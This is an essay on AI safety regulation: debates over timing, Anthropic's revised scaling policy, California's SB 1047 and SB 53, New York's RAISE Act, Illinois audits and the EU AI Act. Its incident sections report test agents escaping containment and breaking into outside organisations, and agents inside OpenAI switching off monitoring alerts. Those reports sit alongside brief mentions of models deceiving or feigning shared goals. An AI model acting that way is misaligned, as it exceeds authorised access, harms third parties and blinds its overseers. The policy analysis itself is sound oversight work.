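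People have answered the dilemma in four main ways. Some hold that AI needs no special rules, and others that it is too early for them. A third group holds that lawmakers should write rules now that take effect only once a dangerous capability appears, and a fourth that developers should face binding duties immediately.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest argument against special rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that the last two determine how quickly AI affects society. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty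 years, until they rebuilt their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to adapt, and existing regulators can handle much of the oversight. They want governments to regulate dangerous uses as they arise, as regulators did when they added circuit breakers to stock markets after the "flash crash" of 2010. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing weights. They think such policies are unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and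 training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the policies are harmful, because if the world relies on a few companies' models, a single failure could do widespread damage.

Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can absorb it. They would, for example, counter AI-assisted bioterrorism by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, measures that work whether or not the attacker used AI. Some of their "no regret" measures are still rules for AI developers, including transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers.

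Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of settling such disputes, which is to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against the burdens of prevention. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many that have happened, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this objection motivated many of the scholars who opposed the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

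Others reach a similar conclusion because they distrust government. According to *Radical Optionality*, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments have weak incentives to care about long-term dangers and strong incentives to protect small, well-organised groups.

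The case for treating AI as a normal technology is weakest on misuse, because criminals can adopt AI without the reorganisation that may take companies decades. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, and rest their case on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. They point out that software has been better than people at finding security flaws for years, and that defenders gained more from it than attackers did. This is encouraging for cybersecurity but may not carry over to biology, where fixes take longer to distribute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring normality from slow adoption, because a technology can arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

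The May 2026 essay also makes their position more a matter of degree. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing of models before release ranks low on that scale, and they accept that it could give defenders useful time. They also admit that resilience requires competent, coordinated government, which the United States has not been good at. Resilience is therefore no easier to achieve than a licensing law, and Congress could easily reject such a law and then fail to fund resilience.

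### Waiting for a clearer danger

People who say “not yet” accept that strong AI may one day need its own rules but think nobody can write good ones today. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate about existential risk to “worrying about turbojet safety in 1920” (quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*). His point has merit because an engineer in 1920 could not have written a useful standard for turbine blades, and a bad one might have led the industry to develop the wrong engine.

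The EU's experience partly supports the case for waiting. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and contained no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add them. A law passed in 2021 would have missed the systems that people now worry about most. But legislators could add the rules fairly quickly because they already had a bill to amend.

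Aviation history also suggests a reply to LeCun. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a law of 1926, more than a decade before the first jet flew. The officials who wrote the early standards knew nothing about jets, but when jets arrived, an authority already had the inspectors and legal powers to deal with them. *Radical Optionality* takes a similar approach to AI. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that its nature is deeply uncertain, so it favours building the government's capacity now. Lawmakers can write the detailed rules later, but the government cannot hire and train a staff of evaluators in a month.

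### Rules that bind when a capability appears

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) offers a way for people to agree on rules without agreeing on when they become necessary. Under an if-then commitment, an idea Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023, if an AI model has capability X (the "tripwire"), then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

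In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model crosses it may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

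People who disagree about when AI will reach a given capability can support the same commitments if strong protections are required only once it does. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the protections next year, while someone who thinks it will never come expects developers to run some tests and carry on as before. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among the researchers who recommended such commitments in a 2024 policy paper in the journal *Science*.

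It is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous enough to need rules. The ideal test would be to give novices a laboratory and a chatbot and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers can run the experiment with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. In practice they mostly give models easier tasks, such as biology questions, because a model that fails those is unlikely to be able to help someone build a weapon. When models start to pass, the developer can no longer use the results as evidence of safety, but a pass does not show that a model is dangerous.

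In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that its model's risk in this area was low. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the “grey zone” and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a model would visibly cross a single threshold.

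Karnofsky has changed his position more than anyone else named here. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of if-then commitments. The new version, dated 24 February 2026, drops the commitment to pause development unilaterally. The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed hackers within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that except by stopping development, perhaps for years, while competitors continued. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections. Karnofsky still credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

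Many readers took the change as a broken promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another argued that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected these policies to work by leading to regulation, and that his 2024 paper had discussed escape clauses for cases where competitors refuse to comply. The paper does discuss them, but it gave readers little reason to expect that a company would drop its central promise before competitors had clearly refused.

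*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the different problem that people tend to find AI behavior less alarming once it is familiar. Tripwires written in 2020 would probably have included an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued.

A statute would prevent companies from rewriting the rules when they become inconvenient, but it would not settle what to do when tests are inconclusive. The legislature would have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof in those cases, and people who expect danger soon would again disagree with those who think it will never come.

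### Binding developers now

The case for immediate duties rests on dangers that arise before release, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it inside the company. An article in Lawfare compares AI with aviation, where separate rules govern the approval of new aircraft, their maintenance and the people who fly them. It recommends regulating the development of AI as well as its deployment and use. Shortly before the article appeared, in October 2023, President Biden had required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

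The journalist Derek Thompson would go further. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him as saying that AI is risky enough to need “extraordinary” regulations that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. He argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because even its developers do not know which abilities a new model will have. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he does not say where the restrictions would end, and they expect demands for government control to grow with each new model.

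Some LessWrong commenters prefer to limit the computing power developers may use. This avoids the grey zone, because a government can measure compute without working out whether a model is dangerous, but it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits, and less than for conditional rules. The critics could reply that conditional rules had made little progress either, and one participant conceded that a critic's early doubts about company policies had held up better than the participant's own view.

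“Bind developers now” therefore covers very different proposals. Duties to report incidents and publish safety practices place little burden on developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them too. Licences and compute limits are far more burdensome, and most of the dispute is about them.

### How much evidence lawmakers should require

Much of the dispute over timing is about how much evidence regulation should require. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that setting a high standard can be a way to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research while their products did harm. They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can more easily study harms that are simple to measure or have happened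 before. As a result, the evidence for an unprecedented danger will look weak until it occurs.

In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, defend basing AI policy on evidence. They want policymakers to define what counts as credible evidence and to ask how much risk AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine. In the meantime, they want governments to encourage testing before release, require more transparency about safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

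The two papers largely agree on what to do first. Casper and his co-authors list fifteen regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, and several match the proposals in *Science*. The papers disagree about severe risks for which evidence is still missing. Casper and his co-authors have the stronger argument here. It is fair to require evidence only if someone is obliged to collect it, and companies currently hold most of it. A disclosure law is a sensible first step even for someone who suspects that the danger is small, because it is the quickest way to find out how large the danger is.

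### A model of gradual adoption

Economists have tried to work out formally when it is better to delay adopting a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has a disastrous flaw.

The model assumes that a disaster would damage every sector that uses the new technology, and that the damage grows with the technology's power, since better AI also writes better disinformation. After a disaster, some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. The model also assumes that society learns about the risk by waiting. Let μ be the probability that the technology is flawed. If a flaw would come to light at rate λ per year, then μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) as long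 as no disaster occurs. With λ at 0.1, a μ of 10% falls to about 4% after ten years without a disaster.

A planner who wants the best outcome for society should switch a sector once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − G)]

O is output with the old technology, αN is output with the new one, and δN is the yearly damage after a disaster. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are g and G, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the chance of a disaster this year (μλ), times the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η), times everything it would then lose, which is the old output plus the damage, minus the new output.

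To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the new technology is already 10% more productive than the old one, which grows by 1% a year. People discount the future at 5% a year, μ starts at 10%, λ is 0.1 and half of all sectors would get stuck. The table gives the number of years a sector should wait.

| Damage after a disaster | New technology grows 2% a year | New technology grows 4% a year |
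|---|---|---|
| Twice the sector's new output | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Four times the sector's new output | 12.0 | 14.3 |

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors. The second column is more surprising, because a better technology leads to a longer wait. Faster growth makes a permanent disaster much worse, and makes a few years' delay matter less compared with the benefits that come later. Unregulated companies adopt too early if others bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

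The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution about it. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it was more productive. That is why Gans (2024) wants governments to look for ways to make adoption more reversible. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, holding back also delays the discovery, so small experiments become more attractive than waiting.

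The model's assumption about learning fits frontier AI badly. It treats a year without damage as evidence of safety because any flaw in the technology was there from the start. But AI developers release a new system every few months, and ten years without damage from weak systems are little evidence that a strong one is safe, so μ may jump back up with each release. The model also assumes that damage occurs only in sectors that have chosen to adopt the technology, so it can't account for a system stolen from a laboratory. And it assumes a single planner, whereas one country that waits cannot make the others wait. The model is a good argument for keeping new AI out of hospitals and power grids until it has a safety record, but it is much less useful for deciding whether developers should need permission to train it.

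### What waiting costs

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, helps show where people disagree. Suppose a rule costs *c* a year and the evidence will be clear in *T* years. Let *H* be the harm that a timely rule would avert, and *q* the chance that the harm comes before a later rule takes effect. Acting now is better if *qH* is greater than *cT*. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, the evidence takes three years and the harm is $500 billion, acting now is better if *q* is above 3/500, or 0.6%.

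| Case | Yearly cost | Years until clear evidence | Harm averted | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1 billion | 3 | $500 billion | 0.6% |
| The rule averts only a tenth of the harm | $1 billion | 3 | $50 billion | 6% |
| It also costs ten times as much | $10 billion | 3 | $50 billion | 60% |

The three rows show that the case for acting now depends heavily on how good the rule is. The case looks decisive in the first row, but a clumsy rule that stops little and costs a lot is justified only if a catastrophe is more likely than not. The experts in the MIT Delphi study, who put most risks above 10%, would probably accept a *q* above 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to supply a number. The formula also omits the loss of freedom that concerns them, and it assumes that a legislature would repeal a rule that proved unnecessary, which legislatures often fail to do. An if-then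 law does well on this test because developers pay for little besides testing until a model reaches the tripwire, which keeps *c* low.

Laws also take time to pass. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, about 1,930 days later. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time doubled roughly every 196 days between 2019 and early 2026. At that rate, 1,930 days is nearly ten doublings, enough to go from a one-minute task to a fifteen-hour one. Progress on messier work has been slower, but the systems lawmakers study while drafting a bill may be very different from those they eventually regulate.

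Campaigners often cite such delays as a reason to start at once, but the strength of that reason depends on whether the government can put powers in place beforehand and use them at short notice. If it cannot, and every law takes five years, a law that Congress starts today takes effect only three years before one that it starts in three years, and neither helps with a disaster next year. Delay favours early action much more if the government can prepare such powers. If the evidence becomes clear after three years, a government that has them can respond then, while one without them is exposed for more than eight years. A steady risk of about 0.2% a year is enough to reach the 0.6% break-even over three years of exposure, compared with about 0.07% a year over eight.

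### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

Sceptics had asked for demonstrated harm rather than speculation, and these incidents provide some. The intrusions were real, the victims had no part in the tests, and the agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. The incidents are also evidence against the “normal technology” premise that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, because these models did damage while the companies were still testing them.

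Requiring developers to contain their agents during tests would hardly be extraordinary by the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor set in May, before the incidents, because the harm has already happened and the requirement would fall on the companies responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor included incident reporting in their list of useful measures from the start.

Nobody died in these incidents, and the losses were far below the scale of a catastrophe. A sceptic can fairly describe the incidents as security failures that better engineering would prevent. LeCun could say that they are failures in early testing, and a reason to improve how testing is done. The evidence is strong enough to justify rules on how companies test and contain their models, and on what they must report when containment fails. It is much weaker support for licensing every frontier model, because it does not show that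 companies would fail again under those lighter rules.

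## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York and Illinois followed. Legislators in both California and New York first passed bills banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the laws those two states eventually enacted mainly require developers to disclose how they manage such risks.

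### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and protection against theft. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

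The bill would also have required developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen enforcement. The attorney general could have sued when a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence.

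The bill divided the industry and the research community. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, who thought that it would hurt open-source developers or that the federal government should write such rules.

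Newsom sided with the bill's opponents, though he did not share all their reasons. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection, quoted in The Hill, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, because a large model would face the same strict standards whether it was drafting emails or helping to run a power grid. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

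In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi responded more directly to Newsom's description of the bill, arguing that the safeguards the bill demanded mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

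Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models. A small model trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen, even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a reason to add a second rule for such models, but it does little to justify leaving the largest ones without a rule in the meantime. His point about use is reasonable for harms that arise when a hospital or a bank adopts a system, but not for dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model.

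### The expert report

Newsom had asked Li and other academics to help California design something better. She led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill.

The group's approach was "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so it wanted them to publish more about their safety practices and independent people to be able to check what they published. It recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and a system, like those in aviation and medicine, for reporting harmful incidents. Like Casper and his co-authors, it drew on the history of tobacco and fossil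 fuels.

The group found training compute the most practical measure based on a developer's costs for triggering legal requirements. But it advised lawmakers to combine compute with other measures, such as risk evaluation results or the number of people a model affects, and to keep the threshold easy to update. This partly supported Newsom's complaint about size. The group also concluded, however, that evidence of serious risk had grown since the veto, and that the chance to set up good rules might not last.

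### What SB 53 requires

Wiener based his second bill, SB 53, on the report, and it adopts key elements of the group's advice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, but counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

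A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators, if at all. It must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

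SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

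Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

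Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

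SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they report dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law provides no state inspectors, so the state will probably learn that a developer has ignored its own framework only if an employee reports it or the developer's publications reveal it.

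Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which BillTrack50 (2025) gives as up to $1 million. This limit is per violation and applies only to large developers. For a company that just qualifies as large, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. That fine is trivial for the leading companies, so the law depends more on embarrassment than on fines.

### Outside verification and the auditor registry

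SB 53 requires developers to describe any use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. California's 2026 additions, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who those evaluators should be. Both were introduced as bills in 2025 and changed in the legislature, so the 2025 drafts are a guide to the laws' design but not to their final terms.

Senator Jerry McNerney based SB 813 on an idea that some scholars call regulatory markets. The government approves private bodies and sets the level of safety they must achieve. Those bodies write the detailed standards and compete for developers' business. In the bill's first version, the attorney general would have approved such a body for three years at a time after examining its plan for keeping risk acceptable. The body could then certify models, monitor them and withdraw certificates, and the attorney general could revoke its approval.

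Certification was voluntary, but it gave developers an incentive: if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the developer could use the certificate as a defence. Supporters thought this would lead developers to accept far more scrutiny than a legislature could impose, and that the scrutiny would come from people who understood the technology. Consumer advocates replied that developers would choose the most lenient certifier and that injured people would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

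The consumer advocates had the stronger argument. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies, paying them to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. A weaker reward, such as treating the certificate as one piece of evidence that a developer took reasonable care, would let a court disagree with a bad certifier but give developers less reason to volunteer. Even without legal protection, a certificate might help a developer win over insurers and cautious customers.

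The 2025 draft of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry where AI auditors would enrol and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors would have to enrol before doing any audit required by state law, disclose what they check and how, and stay independent of the companies they audit. The draft did not require developers to commission audits.

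Under that wording, the registry would have had little to do with frontier models at first, because SB 53 requires no audits. It would still be useful, because if the legislature later made audits compulsory, it would already have a list of auditors, a record of complaints against them and a rule on independence, all of which take time to establish.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines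 to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The table compares the two states' laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties |
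| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept the shorter deadline from its original bill. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to receive developers' filings and write further rules. California has no equivalent office, and its developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles wildfires and earthquakes. Staff assigned to AI filings are more likely to notice when one is late or evasive.

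New York's and California's reporting deadlines differ less than they appear to. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation delays the report. California gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack in July from the victim, days after the attack began, and neither deadline would have made it notice sooner.

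Illinois's SB 315 restored the audit requirement. It mandates annual independent audits from 2028, which makes Illinois the strictest of the three states on verification. Nearly all of GovAI's experts favoured outside audits, though not necessarily compulsory ones. The requirement could have effects far outside Illinois, because developers offer the same model across the country. If an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own safety rules, that finding will interest California's attorney general. The value of the audits will depend on what auditors may see and publish. Auditors bound by redactions like those Anthropic imposed on METR could reassure the public without giving it any way to check their conclusions.

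### What lawmakers dropped

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The two bills also differ in who sets the safety standard. SB 1047 set a standard that a developer had to meet before release, and a court could have decided that the developer had not met it. SB 53 lets the developer set its own standard and penalises it for failing to publish or follow that standard. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it therefore complies with that duty.

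California also dropped the Board of Frontier Models, the compulsory shutdown capability, and the duties on companies that rent out computing power. A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause in September, shortly before the final votes.

These cuts won over much of the opposition. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, responded favourably after Newsom signed SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the three sponsors of SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 in favour. Trade associations and some investors remained opposed, mostly because they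 wanted a single federal law instead of separate state laws.

But SB 53 does not address Newsom's first objection when he vetoed SB 1047, which was that the bill covered only the largest models. The law he signed has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so a start-up that spends billions of dollars on training but sells nothing does not have to publish a framework, however capable its model is. SB 53 also takes no more account of how people use a model. If model size had been the decisive problem, SB 53 should have been harder to sign than SB 1047. More likely, Newsom thought the earlier bill placed too heavy a burden on the industry, and SB 53 reduced that burden.

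*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) credits the law with protecting the public while allowing innovation to continue. But neither California nor New York gives its officials the power under these laws to stop a release, so people who wanted SB 1047 because they thought a company might release a dangerous model have not got what they asked for.

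### Enforcement and the suit against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which lets developers write their own rules vaguely and then present their own reading as the correct one.

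California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety practices followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, after OpenAI ignored or missed signs that they had escaped their test environment. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but told the public about only 27 incidents.

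IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some were still serious. Bonta claims that in June OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two laws that predate SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The suit does not rest directly on SB 53, but SB 53 could matter indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition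 Law.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. The July attack killed and injured nobody, so it does not clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports another allegation that comes closer, based on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This would meet the definition only if the agents had used deception and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also contains no general duty to test models safely, the duty Bonta says OpenAI neglected.

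The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for penalties, while Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines look small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far higher for the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement.

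OpenAI says it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards since July. Its spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. His objection is partly fair, because Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests. But a prosecutor can begin with one company, and other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own.

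No court has yet ruled on this, and public nuisance is an unpredictable basis for a suit. Local governments in California used it against lead paint makers and obtained a $305 million settlement, but the case took 19 years. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against an opioid manufacturer because it thought the trial judge had stretched nuisance law too far. OpenAI will probably argue that Bonta is doing the same, and that the legislature did not intend courts to impose a duty to prevent harm, since it considered such a duty in SB 1047 and then required only disclosure.

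## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a very capable model to reduce the severe risks it poses, not merely disclose how it manages them. California's legislature passed a similar duty in SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply and have a model taken off the market. These rules take up a few articles of a long law that mostly covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring and border control.

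### Which models fall under the rules

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Because "a wide range" is vague, the European Commission applies a simpler test in its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, which counts a model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

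Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the definition, which is a risk that is specific to the most powerful capabilities of general-purpose models and could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, so strong AI would qualify as soon as someone sold it in the EU, even though the definition does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

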